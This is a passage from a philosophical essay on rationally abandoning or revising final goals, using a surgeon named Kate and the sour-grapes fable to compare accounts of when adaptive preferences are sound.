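The two groups are equally satisfied on average, but sixty runners in one group got what they had all wanted at the start, compared with none in the other. If the forty had rated their lives at 3, the group that gave up would have come out ahead on wellbeing. By the runners' original goal, giving up would still have been much the worse choice. (If they had cared about avoiding disappointment as well as racing, the comparison could come out differently.)

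Wellbeing is an external standard for judging a decision, and because of hedonic adaptation, a person may return to her usual level of satisfaction whether the decision was good or bad. Whether her contentment rests on self-deception is a separate question.

It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that a person chose badly because she feels bad afterwards. Someone who gives up a hopeless goal may be miserable for months and still have chosen well, because she has stopped putting money and effort into it. To judge her choice, we would need to know what she could have expected from continuing, given the evidence she had at the time. Neither questionnaire covers this. Wrosch's starts from the premise that the person has to stop, so it measures how she copes with stopping rather than whether stopping was the right choice.

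### Too early and too late

The evidence that people give up goals too late is stronger than the evidence that they give up too early. Research on sunk costs and escalating commitment examines why people keep investing time or money in a goal as their chances of success fall. In an experiment with an unattainable goal, Ntoumanis and colleagues found that people who realised sooner that they couldn't reach it were more likely to invest in an alternative. People who pursued the goal because they enjoyed or identified with it found it harder to stop thinking about it, even after they had stopped working on it.

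But these experiments make it hard to detect when people give up too early. When an anagram has no solution, every extra minute is wasted, so the person who gives up first does best. That person might also give up first on a hard anagram that has a solution. Outside the laboratory, someone who abandons a degree or a business seldom finds out whether another year would have been enough. The survey by Kappes and Greve offers a hint that giving up easily lowers confidence, since people who never persist get few chances to see themselves succeed. But the results could also mean that people with little confidence give up sooner.

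Kappes and Schattke conclude that researchers still need to think more about when giving up a goal is warranted, partly because people often can't tell whether a goal is attainable. Researchers could study this experimentally by giving people tasks with known chances of success, randomly assigning them to stop at different times, and measuring both what they achieved and what they missed out on elsewhere.

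People can plan in advance when to reconsider a strategy. Henderson and colleagues compared two plans for people whose strategy might be failing. Some planned to abandon it if they received a certain kind of negative feedback, and others planned to think at that point about whether it was still suitable. Those who planned to abandon it were more likely to stop than people who had simply resolved to do their best, but they no longer responded to signs that their results were improving. Those who planned to think still responded to how well the strategy was working, and could continue or change it accordingly.

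## Reasoning about which goals to have

A person who plans to rethink her strategy when it starts failing is preparing to reason about means. Philosophers disagree about whether she could also reason about what she ultimately wants. Instrumentalists hold that a choice of means can be more or less rational but a final goal can't. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) quotes Bertrand Russell's claim that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends".

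### What instrumentalists deny

Instrumentalists usually trace their view to Hume, who may not have held it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hume thought that only beliefs can be unreasonable. If a driver stays on the wrong road because she believes it leads to Memphis, the fault lies in her belief, not her intention. Many philosophers therefore read Hume as a sceptic about all practical reasoning, including reasoning about means. Suppose a hotel guest knows the building is on fire, intends to live, and knows he has to go out through the window, but sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. On that reading, Hume can't explain what is wrong with the guest, because the guest has no false beliefs. A defensible instrumentalism therefore needs the rule that people should take the means to their ends, which Hume may have rejected.

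Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defends a version with such a rule and a demanding account of what an end is. Roughly, a person wants something for its own sake if picturing it fully and accurately, while sober and undistracted, would please her more than picturing its absence. On this view, only desires of this kind give her reasons. Collecting stamps is in itself no more rational than collecting coins, and if someone wants to count blades of grass for its own sake, and none of her other desires is at stake, she should count them.

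Fehige's instrumentalist can still revise her desires. She has good reason to get rid of a craving for cigarettes, or a love for somebody who will never return it, if she would then get more of what she wants overall. Fehige knows of no other rational guide for revising desires. Following this one wouldn't mean changing projects constantly, because each new project takes different skills, friends and tools, and people's enthusiasm would soon run out.

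This standard allows more changes than the one in the case for keeping final goals fixed, where an agent judged every change by its present goals. Fehige also counts a person's past and future desires, partly to keep things simple. A person can then have a reason to adopt a goal because it will be easy to satisfy. Fehige accepts this, and agrees with the Stoic philosopher Epictetus that it is wise to want events to happen as they do. He excludes only changes so radical that the resulting person would be someone else.

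### The regress problem

Suppose Kate, a surgeon, works eighty hours a week, and a friend tells her that she should care less about surgery and more about her family. If the friend's reason is that Kate would be happier, and Kate wants to be happy, this is an ordinary means-ends argument in which caring more about her family is the means. If the reason is that family life is more worthwhile than surgery, whatever Kate wants, the friend has to defend that standard. The defence will appeal either to another of Kate's goals or to another standard, which also needs a defence.

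The chain of reasons for a goal either never ends or stops at something without further support. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought there had to be at least one reason that "holds itself up", a view Schmidtz sets out to challenge. Instrumentalists end the chain at whatever the person wants.

But their own rule raises the same problem, because Kate can ask why she should take the means to her goals. It doesn't help to answer that being rational is one of her goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with a puzzle philosophers have adapted from Lewis Carroll. A man wants something, knows what it takes to get it, and does nothing. If we persuade him to adopt the goal of doing what instrumental rationality requires, he will do nothing about that goal either. He lacks a disposition to act on his goals, and another goal can't give him one.

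The philosopher James Dreier argues that instrumental reasoning has a special status because nobody can give reasons to a person who never moves from ends to means. He may be right, but needing this disposition doesn't determine which reasons a person has. Offering such a person further reasons leads to a regress under every theory of practical reason, so the regress alone can't show that only the choice of means can be rational.

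### Kate looks for a career

Schmidtz tries to escape the regress with means-ends reasoning alone. In his example, a teenager named Kate wants a career but has no idea which one. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school and comes to care about surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her first goal, to settle on a career, a maieutic end, which is an end a person achieves by coming to have other ends. The term comes from the comparison of Socrates' teaching to midwifery.

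This seems to make surgery a mere means to having a career. Schmidtz replies that Kate's reason for choosing a goal can differ from her reason for pursuing it. Someone might cultivate a love of writing because it will help him get a university job, and still want to write after he retires.

Kate also still has a reason to perform surgery once her search for a career is over. If she operated only for prestige and stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to go on. But she stops looking for a career because she has found one, and she may still value having a career. Similarly, a driver values her parked car but has to pursue it only if the brake fails and it rolls away.

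Schmidtz treats looking for a career or a partner as a way of looking for something to live for, which gives Kate a reason to want a career in the first place. Having something to live for strengthens her will to survive, and surviving lets her pursue surgery and whatever else she has come to care about. This justification is circular, but Schmidtz denies that it is viciously circular, because its links have empirical content. A bare instinct to survive may start the process, but he compares it to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, and not to the foundations of a building.

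The circle shows how each of Kate's choices can support the others. But a feud with the neighbours could play the same role in someone's life, if it gave them a reason to get up in the morning. Schmidtz doesn't claim otherwise, since he set out to show that final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se". He extends means-ends rationality to the choice of final ends, which instrumentalists usually leave out, but he doesn't give Kate a standard that is independent of what she wants. Fehige lists him among the broadly instrumentalist writers, while noting that some of them are borderline cases. Still, if Schmidtz is right, Russell was wrong to say that reason has nothing to do with the choice of ends.

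Means-ends rationality can also rule out some combinations of goals. *Rational choice* defines a person's choices as irrational if some sequence of decisions could lead her to a result she would not have picked from all those available at the start. Suppose she would pick one glass of wine if she could have none, one or two, but always picks two when the choice is between one and two. At a party, the host offers her a first glass and then a second. If she refuses the first, she gets none, and if she accepts it, she ends up with two. Neither answer gets her the one glass she would have picked at the start, because her choices among the results conflict. But such limits are weak. The definition allows someone to prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and it doesn't help Kate choose between surgery and playing jazz.

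### Surgery or jazz

Any career would end Kate's search, so she needs another basis for choosing one. Schmidtz suggests comparing goals by how much they would give her to live for, which isn't the same as how important they are. Coaching a children's football team may give a person more to live for than trying to end world hunger, if the larger task only overwhelms her. Kate enjoys playing jazz guitar for its own sake, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her the sense of competence she gets from medicine. The goal should also be hard enough to hold her interest. People who build model ships, for example, would get bored if a ship took only a moment to assemble.

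Satisfaction is not a sufficient test. Schmidtz imagines a chess grandmaster who is as satisfied as he can be, but partly because his devotion to chess has withered his capacity to care about anything else. He may have less to live for than he could have had, and if he ever tires of chess he will have nothing. (Schmidtz adds that single-minded lives don't always go wrong, so outsiders should be careful about judging them.)

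Kate may find that no career stands out. At some point, though, staying undecided has too many drawbacks, and it becomes rational to pick one and hope to grow into it. A car buyer who can't rank the last few cars on her list also has to just pick one, so this kind of choice isn't limited to choosing goals.

### When Kate can no longer operate

Now suppose that after fifteen years as a surgeon, Kate develops a tremor that she never saw coming, and she can't operate.

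If the surgeon valued only operating and judged every change by that goal, the case for keeping final goals fixed would have strange implications for her. If her hands will never recover, she will perform no more operations whether she keeps the goal or replaces it, so she has no reason to prefer either. But suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a cure, after which she could perform another 1,000 operations if she still wanted to. Keeping the goal then gives an expected 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 operations, and giving it up gives none. She should therefore keep the goal and wait for the cure, however empty the years of waiting are.

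Schmidtz's Kate also wants something to live for, so when she loses her career in surgery, finding a career becomes a goal again. She starts with that need, her abilities and the openings she can find, and ends with a new final goal. But she can't choose as freely as she did as a teenager. In another of Schmidtz's examples, Kate loses her husband in a car accident. She used to say that there are lots of fish in the sea, but she can't replace him with just anyone, because her devotion to him has changed who could take his place. She may come to want a partner again, but that takes time. Surgery could easily be just as hard to replace.

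Schmidtz gives Kate ways to judge a possible new goal but leaves open how she might come across one. John Dewey, Henry Richardson and Elijah Millgram offer different accounts of how people arrive at their goals.

### Correcting the goal along with the means

Dewey, an American pragmatist, thought of an end as a working proposal, which people correct, together with the means, as they act on it and find out what it involves. He rejected the view that people first fix their ends and then look for means.

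Kate first proposes to get back into the operating theatre with the help of medication. The drug steadies her hands but slows her thinking. She now doubts the goal as well as the drug, because she wanted to operate with a clear head. She ends up planning difficult operations that her colleagues carry out. She started with a problem, a provisional goal and a method, and her attempt has changed both the goal and the method.

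An instrumentalist can explain all this without any change in Kate's final goals. Kate valued clear thinking all along, and when she learned that the drug has a side effect, she swapped one intermediate goal for another. The example as it stands doesn't withstand this reply. An instrumentalist would find the case harder to explain if planning operations, which Kate took up as second best, gradually became what she cared about most. But then we would need to know whether she had any reason for that change or whether habit had caused it.

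According to Garver's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's 1994 book of the same name, Dewey was also motivated by the thought that belief in ultimate ends contributed to fanaticism. Even if it did, the belief could still be true. An instrumentalist could also agree that people should hold their ends less rigidly, since most people already have the goal of avoiding fanaticism.

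### Making a vague goal specific

Richardson argues that people can determine their final ends rationally. In an earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he proposed that a person should specify a guiding end in the way that best fits all her other ends. Her trained perception of the situation helps her notice those other ends. She starts with a vague end and makes it more definite in light of her other ends and the circumstances.

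Kate may always have wanted to be a good doctor, and for fifteen years this meant operating. After the tremor, she has to work out what else it could mean, such as teaching anatomy nearby or working in a clinic in another town. Deliberation can also lead someone to drop the original goal. As Garver summarises the argument, a person might start out wanting to be a doctor and find that law school looks better the more she learns about medicine.

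Richardson answers the regress by saying that no ultimate principle has to end the argument and that the deliberator herself decides when to stop. He also criticises the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick for seeking a few general axioms from which everything else would follow, since some of our firmest judgements are quite concrete. Kate may be surer that she wants to be home in the evenings than of any theory of the good life, and she can revise her more general aims to fit that wish.

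Schmidtz objects to treating specification as deliberation about final ends. A person can deliberate about whether to run two miles without deliberating about whether to get some exercise. In the same way, Kate can choose between teaching and the clinic without asking whether to be a good doctor. The objection seems right about Kate but not about the person who gives up medicine for law.

An instrumentalist has an answer to that case too. *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality* discusses a theory on which giving up one of two conflicting ends is itself instrumental reasoning. Someone who realises that she can't both swim in a race and watch a football match gives up one of them. But noticing the conflict doesn't determine which to give up, and Richardson's idea of fit would have to help with that choice.

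But fit can be an unstable guide. Suppose Kate wants to see patients, be home in the evenings and live near her parents. Teaching satisfies the last two and the clinic only the first, so teaching fits better. If her parents move to the town with the clinic, the clinic satisfies two and teaching only one, so the clinic fits better, although nothing about medicine or teaching has changed. Counting is cruder than what Richardson has in mind, but a subtler measure could reverse in the same way. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) identifies this danger for coherence theories in general. Unless they include some stability over time, a small change in circumstances can radically alter which goals are most coherent, and a person may spend her life revising her goals to match.

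Even if the measure were stable, Kate could ask why she should care about fit. If the answer is that fit helps her achieve more of her ends together, the argument is instrumental, and any claim that fit matters apart from that needs its own defence. Garver raises the more practical worry that people who hold an end for reasons can later find reasons to give it up, so some may think it safer to accept their ends without reasons.

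### Learning what is worth wanting

Millgram argues that unforeseen events can suddenly make a person's existing desires obsolete, because "our world is full of new and surprising things", a remark Fehige quotes. If her desires never responded to such surprises, she would keep pursuing goals that no longer suited her life, so she has to be able to learn new interests from experience. Millgram calls this practical induction because she moves from particular experiences to a general judgement about what is worth wanting, as a scientist moves from observations to a general claim.

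Suppose a colleague falls ill and Kate agrees to teach her class, expecting to be bored. Instead she finds it absorbing, as she does the next class and a third with weaker students. She concludes that teaching is worth doing for its own sake. Like any inductive conclusion, this might be wrong. The first class may have pleased her mainly because she had expected so little, and hedonic adaptation could remove that part of the pleasure within a few weeks. Later classes can therefore count for or against her conclusion.

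This account fits an unforeseen setback best of the three, because Kate doesn't need to have already had a suitable goal, even a vague one. But it's unclear what the classes are evidence of. If they show that teaching will satisfy her, an instrumentalist can accept everything Millgram says. If they show that teaching is worth wanting whether or not it satisfies her, Millgram needs an account of value that doesn't depend on desire, and the regress begins again with that account.

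### Discovery or change?

Fehige's general reply to such examples is that they show people finding out what they already wanted. He discusses Richardson's story of a politician who plans to impress voters by being seen to help the homeless. As the politician thinks the plan through, he sees how appalling their condition is, and using them in his campaign begins to disgust him. He ends up wanting to help them whether or not he gets elected. Richardson says the politician has adopted a new final end, while Fehige says he has discovered one he already had. Fehige asks in what sense somebody could ever have desired a thing if he would stop desiring it as soon as he looked at it a little harder.

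The reply works for the politician, who changes his mind only by thinking harder about what his plan involves. Whether it works for Kate depends on how she would have responded to a full and accurate picture of teaching at twenty-five, before she had ever operated. If it would have delighted her, then by Fehige's definition she already wanted to teach, and the classes revealed it. But if it would have left her indifferent, and she could care about teaching only after fifteen years of operating and the loss of it, then by the same definition she did not want to teach at twenty-five and does now. In that case her preference has changed fundamentally, and the discovery reply fails.

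An instrumentalist could reply that the picture wasn't full enough because it left out how those fifteen years would change her. But if a full picture has to include becoming a person who loves teaching, then anyone could be said to have wanted anything. This would be as arbitrary as the hidden commodities that economists have to posit if they insist that tastes never change.

Fehige's second reply covers this case. If the change is good for Kate, it will bring her more desire fulfilment, so an instrumentalist can recommend it. But this brings back the regress, because while Kate still cares only about operating, she needs a reason to give any weight to desires she doesn't yet have. Fehige answers that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are fulfilled, and that it is irrational for her not to do what she believes is best for her. Many people would agree, but this answer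 defends a standard for choosing among desires, which goes beyond serving the desires Kate has now. It also requires her to compare the fulfilment of old and new desires, and the standard theory provides no common scale for doing so.

Kate can avoid that problem if she has Schmidtz's maieutic end. Before she teaches her first class, she may have no desire to teach, and she may not care how satisfied her future self would be as a teacher. But if she now wants something to live for, she already has a reason to try teaching and to let herself become attached to it. An agent that values only A has no such reason, because nothing it wants requires acquiring new goals.

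## Telling sound revision from sour grapes

Kate has a reason to let herself become attached to teaching because she wants something to live for. But if she could become just as attached to anything else, she would have no reason to choose teaching over counting ceiling tiles. She wouldn't need to look for a career, since whatever she was already doing would soon be what she wanted most.

An agent whose wants adapt without limit will be content whatever happens, so it has no reason to act. Take a person who rates one job at 0.9 and another at 0.3, on a scale where 1 is complete satisfaction. Getting used to a job closes a share k of the gap between her rating and 1. If k is 0.5, she ends up at 0.95 in the better job and 0.65 in the worse one. In terms of later satisfaction, the advantage of choosing well is

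(1 − k) × (0.9 − 0.3)

This is 0.6 without adaptation, 0.3 when k is 0.5, and 0 when adaptation is complete. By her present ratings she should still choose the better job, but once she has fully adapted to either job she has no reason to leave it.

Other people would also be unable to use her preferences to decide how to help her. The philosopher Richard Holton notes in a preface to the social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) that if people's preferences are infinitely adaptive, anything we do will satisfy them. In that case, we can't decide what to do by asking what would satisfy them.

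In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and then gives her very strong preferences for whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will strongly want it to be even. She can't protect herself by preferring that nobody interfere with her preferences, because the machine can change that preference first. If morality consists in satisfying as many preferences as possible, we ought to plug everybody into the machine, which many people would find repugnant.

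But Zinke also describes a case where changing a preference seems right. A teenager called Ann longs to be a pop star, but she has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport. To tell such cases from the machine, Zinke considers the rule that we should satisfy people's existing preferences and change them only if that is impossible. The rule covers when to change a preference but not how. Ann might give up singing because she discovers that she loves painting, or because she convinces herself that all singers are frauds.

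### The fox's mistake

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis. He can't reach them, so he says they are too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

In the book's title chapter, *Sour grapes*, Elster questions judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so it is hard to justify excluding him by appealing to a preference that the exclusion produced.

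The fox is also wrong about the grapes, which are not sour. Holton points out that the fox could have stopped wanting them, or even come to want not to eat them, without making any mistake. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm makes a similar remark at the start of the chapter, saying that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

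Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* separates these possibilities more finely. In "Hellenistic adaptation", named after the Stoics and Epicureans, a person stops wanting something because wanting it was making her unhappy and she had little chance of getting it. She need not think any worse of it. In what Breakey calls sour grapes, she concludes from her own failure to get something that nobody should want it. In a third response, she works up a dislike of the thing and dwells on its defects, but still wants it as much as ever. If it becomes available, she drops the dislike and admits that she wanted it all along.

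These responses can look the same from outside. A man who says he is over a former lover may no longer want her, may have persuaded himself that she was never kind, or may be going over her faults every evening because he misses her.

### Behind the fox's back

Elster starts with how desires change. According to Elster, a drive the fox is unaware of adjusts his desires to what he can get. In character planning, by contrast, a person deliberately shapes her own desires, as a Stoic or Buddhist does to make them fit the world.

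Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, describes the other processes that Elster distinguishes from sour grapes. One is learning. A farmer who returns to the countryside after working in the city may prefer it because he has now tried both, or out of habit, and the two are hard to tell apart. Another is precommitment, in which a person changes her options but keeps her preferences, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. The processes can combine. A soldier who asks to go to the front may want to remove his chance of staying safe and also hope that combat will make him braver.

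Elster noticed two typical differences between sour grapes and character planning. The first is that people with sour grapes tend to disparage what they can't have, while people who plan their character tend to value what they can have more highly. The second is that people with sour grapes tend to change their wants more than they need to, as the fox did when he came to despise the grapes instead of just ceasing to want them. People who plan their character can aim to match their wants exactly to what is possible for them.

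This contrast is hard to express in terms of utility. Say the fox rates grapes at 8 and acorns at 5. If grapes fall to 2, he has downgraded the grapes, and if acorns rise to 11, he has come to appreciate acorns. Either way, he now prefers acorns by 3 points. Because a utility scale has no natural zero, utility theory can't distinguish the two changes when these are his only options. As Mongin observes, Elster needs a richer theory here but doesn't supply one.

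Elster also came to think he had exaggerated how far people can choose their own character. A person can't become spontaneous by trying to be, and an insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep usually stays awake. If Kate resolved to love teaching by Christmas, she might watch herself too closely to enjoy her classes.

*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) shows that none of Elster's descriptions cleanly separates sour grapes from character planning. Elster calls sour grapes a purely causal process, but character planning presumably has causes too. He says sour grapes is unconscious, but people become hungry or sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks this makes their desire for food or sleep suspect. He also says that drives shape preferences in sour grapes, whereas in character planning a person's preferences about her own preferences shape them. But somebody who is always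 hungry might deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more, which is clearly planning even though a drive lies behind it.

The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a problem case in the other direction, in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants not to have such disobedient wishes, so she unconsciously suppresses this one. A preference about her preferences has shaped what she wants, but few people would call the result sound.

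### Freedom to choose otherwise

Elster also proposes that if a person wants to do something, and is free both to do it and not to do it, then a lack of alternatives can't have made her want it. The fox doesn't meet this condition because he isn't free to eat the grapes. He would meet it if somebody lowered the vine and he still walked away.

Elster's condition helps rule out sour grapes, but it can't show that a want is sound in other respects. Colburn borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. In the interval, the audience want ice cream. They meet the condition because they are free to buy it or not, even though the cinema caused the desire.

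A preference can also be sound even if the person had no alternative. As Breakey notes, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum accepts that adults are better off for having given up a childhood wish to fly, though they were never free to fly. Kate isn't free to operate either, but it would be odd to conclude that she can't have a sound preference for teaching until her tremor goes away.

Elster has further criteria for when a person's wants are her own, and Mongin finds that they conflict. Under one, we can presume her wants are her own if she most wants something she can't have, because she evidently hasn't trimmed them to fit her options. Another, which Elster proposes more tentatively, rules out a change that reverses her ranking of two options. Elster thinks people's wants became more autonomous during the Industrial Revolution. They came to want a fairer industrial society than the one they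 had, which satisfies the first criterion. But in Elster's account they also reversed their ranking of the old way of life and the new one, which violates the second.

### Fit with a person's other reasons

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. According to Colburn's summary, a person with sour grapes changes her preference for one particular thing without reconsidering her preferences about things of that type. In character planning, she can also adjust the reasons behind her ranking.

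The fox may still love ripe grapes. If a farmer set down a bowl of grapes from the same vine, the fox would have the same reasons to want them as he had an hour earlier. He scorns only the grapes on the trellis, and nothing else he values supports that exception. By contrast, someone who concludes that she has been eating too much sugar, and so loses interest in grapes, raisins and cake, has changed her reasons along with her preference.

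But a thorough self-deceiver can meet this standard. If the fox's contempt spread from these grapes to all grapes, and then to everyone who enjoys fruit, his preferences would become more coherent but also more absurd. The philosopher David Zimmerman makes the related complaint that Bovens overlooks important variants of sour grapes by concentrating on the content of preferences.

A sound change in preference can also conflict at first with a person's other evaluations. Kate may love teaching medicine for months while still half believing that people teach it because they weren't good enough to practise it. That conflict seems to be a reason to reconsider the old prejudice rather than the new preference.

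### Endorsement on reflection

For the philosopher Donald Bruckner, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it, even if she never does examine it. Whether she would endorse it matters more than how she acquired it.

Breakey supports this with the example of Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. As an adult, free of her parents, she loves the game and would feel a real loss if somebody stopped her from playing. Her parents wronged her, but that is no reason for her to give up tennis or for others to disregard her wish to play.

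Breakey expects that most Hellenistic adaptation would also pass. Most people want to be happy, and wanting what they can't get brings disappointment, worry and conflict with their other desires. (Questionnaire studies also link letting go to lower distress, though only weakly.) The exception is a person who has misjudged what will make her happy. Breakey's example comes from Epictetus, who described fourteen-year-old girls who saw that men valued them only for pleasure and so began to put all their hopes in their appearance. They may not have known what other sources of happiness they had, or how soon this one would fade. If they had known, they would probably not have endorsed the preference.

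So the verdict depends on how much a person knows when she reflects. With little information, the girls and Friedman's obedient wife might endorse their preferences. But if a person has to know everything relevant about every alternative, hardly anyone could pass, since people can't fully know what a life they never lived would have been like.

This standard also fails when adaptation is unlimited. If Zinke's machine makes people want everything to be as it is, they will also want the preferences it gave them, and will endorse them however long they reflect. People can recognize a bad change by reflecting only if they still hold some of the values they had before it.

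### Whether the process could survive being noticed

Colburn returns to how the preference arose, but objects to covert influence rather than to all unconscious processes. An influence is covert if it can explain what a person wants only while it stays hidden from her. Colburn holds that autonomy consists of deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision, and that covert influence prevents the first.

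The cinema audience, for example, think they want ice cream because it is delicious. If they learn about the hidden frames, they may go on wanting it, but for a reason they now recognise, such as the heat in the cinema. Or they may disown the desire and experience it as an unwelcome craving. Either way, they no longer sincerely hold a desire that the hidden frames alone explain.

The influence on the fox is covert in the same way. He couldn't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he realised that his only ground for the belief was that he couldn't reach them. A Stoic can say openly that she gave up wanting grapes because they were out of reach. Many ordinary preferences also pass this test, because the influences on them are unconscious but not covert. A hungry person who learns that low blood sugar made her want lunch still wants lunch for the same reason as before.

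I think this is the best of these accounts of what has gone wrong with the fox, and it explains why being unaware of a process isn't always a problem. But it is an account of autonomy, and a change can be covert and still help. The factory manager came to value production labour because she kept being surprised by the effects of a theft she didn't know about. If she had understood the surprises, they would have stopped, so the influence arguably had to stay hidden. Yet in many cases, valuing production labour got her more of what she had originally wanted.

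A person can also make a troubling change with full awareness. Zimmerman worries about people who have had nearly all their options taken away and who consciously set about eliminating the desires that make them miserable. Colburn replies that character planning supports a person's autonomy only if she would approve, on reflection, of the kind of person she is trying to become. This again raises the question of how much she has to know when she reflects.

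### People who adapt to deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and Nussbaum raise an objection about whole populations. People who have lived with poverty, abuse or discrimination may come to accept very little. A government that went by what they say they want would find no reason to change anything, and would do least for those who had suffered longest. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we should judge a society by an objective list of human goods, or "capabilities", and not only by how well it satisfies people's preferences.

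Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. Breakey replies that Vasanti still hates the abuse, so she hasn't adapted her preferences, but she believes that she can do nothing about it or that her wishes don't matter. A utilitarian can give full weight to her wish for the abuse to stop and reject her belief that this wish doesn't matter. Asking her only whether she accepts her situation would miss the wish.

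Breakey adds that this limit to adaptation may show that some control over one's life is a basic need. People can get used to many hardships, but when they are powerless in most areas of their lives, they tend to become helpless and resigned instead of content. Such a need would support Nussbaum's list more than undermine it. The limit also suggests that real people are far from the extreme case of unlimited adaptation.

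Not everyone who adapts is merely resigned. A woman forbidden to work outside the home may stop wanting to and find satisfaction elsewhere. Breakey thinks this can be a reasonable way to live under an unreasonable rule. She has made the best of her options, and other people should respect her preference when deciding what happens to her. But her reason for the preference was that the rule was in force. That doesn't show that a working life would be wrong for her daughters or that the rule should stay, and she would be making the fox's mistake if she concluded that it did.

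Suppose the government then lifts the rule and has to decide how many jobs and training places to provide. If it goes by what the older women say they want, it will provide too few for the younger women, who never had to give up the idea of working. If it forces the older women into jobs for their own good, it will override preferences they may have good reason to keep.

This reply defends the women without defending the deprivation, but it doesn't fully answer Sen and Nussbaum. If a woman is entirely content, we can't explain what was wrong with taking away her other options by appealing only to her present preferences. We could appeal to what she wanted before or to what she would have wanted with more options. Otherwise we need a standard that doesn't depend on preferences, which is what Sen and Nussbaum propose.

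### Whether adaptation is the problem

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that adaptation itself does not make a preference defective. If an adaptive preference is defective, it has some other flaw, which would also make a preference defective if the person's options had played no part in forming it.

The examples so far fit this view well. The fox's belief is false, and would be just as false if he had got it from a misleading guidebook. The obedient wife's upbringing shaped her values, but it could equally have given her an ambition far beyond her reach. The cinema created a desire for ice cream, though ice cream was available all along. But the adult who no longer hopes to fly has adapted to her circumstances, and nobody thinks anything is wrong with her.

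Dorsey seems right about what makes a preference unsound, but adaptation can still be evidence that a preference is unsound. If a man starts to think badly of some grapes a minute after he fails to reach them, the timing is evidence that he is deceiving himself, because failing to reach grapes is no evidence about how they taste. The same change of opinion would not be suspicious if he had just tasted one.

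### Two rejected applicants

A medical school rejects Daniel and Maria. Within a week Daniel is telling his friends that doctors are greedy and do more harm than good, although he has learned nothing new about them. He still admires nurses and paramedics for looking after the sick. Maria takes a job teaching biology because she has to earn a living, and expects to hate it. After two years she loves it and would rather teach than practise medicine, though she still thinks medicine is a fine profession.

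| Test | Daniel sneers at medicine | Maria loves teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Elster: was the person free to choose otherwise? | Not met, since he couldn't become a doctor | Partly met, since she could leave teaching, but not for medicine |
| Bovens: does the new preference fit the person's other reasons? | No, because he admires nurses for similar work | Yes, because she values explaining things and seeing students improve |
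| Bruckner: would the person endorse it on reflection? | Probably not | Yes |
| Colburn: could the influence survive the person's awareness of it? | No, because he couldn't keep his opinion if he saw that it rested only on the rejection | Yes, because she knows the rejection led her to teaching and loves it anyway |
| Dorsey: is anything wrong apart from adaptation? | Yes, he holds a belief without evidence | No |

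Most of the tests give the same results for this pair, which is partly why the examples are easy to judge. The results differ if, ten years later, Daniel has come to distrust nurses and paramedics as well and has an answer to every objection. His preferences now fit together, and he would endorse them on reflection, but he still fails Colburn's test if he could not hold these views while recognising that they all grew out of the rejection.

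Daniel could also reach a sound preference this way. While collecting arguments against medicine, he might find good evidence about its long hours and realise that he would have been miserable as a doctor. His aversion began as sour grapes, but it has a different explanation if this evidence would now be enough to keep him away from medicine. He can then admit that he first looked for the evidence out of wounded pride.

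Maria's case is less settled than it looks in the table. If she had a good chance of getting in at the second attempt, she may have given up too soon, judged by what she wanted at the time. None of these tests covers that question, because a person can give up a goal too early and still come to love what she does next for sound reasons.

### Belief or desire?

The tests are often hard to apply because we can't see which part of the person's mind has changed. Daniel may have changed his beliefs about doctors or his desire to be one. The fox has learned only that the grapes are too high, which is no evidence about their taste, so new information can't explain his sneer. That leaves the other two sources of change in Bradley's models, which are the fox's prior beliefs and his fundamental desires.

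Say the fox rates eating sweet grapes at 10, eating sour ones at −5 and walking away at 0. At first he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the grapes are sweet:

EU(eat) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7

If his estimate drops to 20 per cent and his tastes stay the same, eating is worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2

If his estimate stays at 80 per cent but he now rates sweet grapes at −1.25, eating is worth

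0.8 × (−1.25) + 0.2 × (−5) = −2

A fox who now believes the grapes are sour and a fox who has lost his taste for sweet grapes would both refuse them if somebody lowered the vine, and both would expect the same loss from eating them. A fox who hasn't changed also walks away while the grapes are out of reach. To tell the three apart, we could offer each fox some grapes he knows to be sweet, and a bet that costs 0.5 and pays 1 if the grapes on the trellis are sweet.

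| What has changed in the fox | Grapes out of reach | Same grapes within reach | Grapes he knows to be sweet | The bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Walks away | Eats | Eats | Accepts |
| His belief about these grapes | Walks away | Refuses | Eats | Refuses |
| His taste for grapes | Walks away | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

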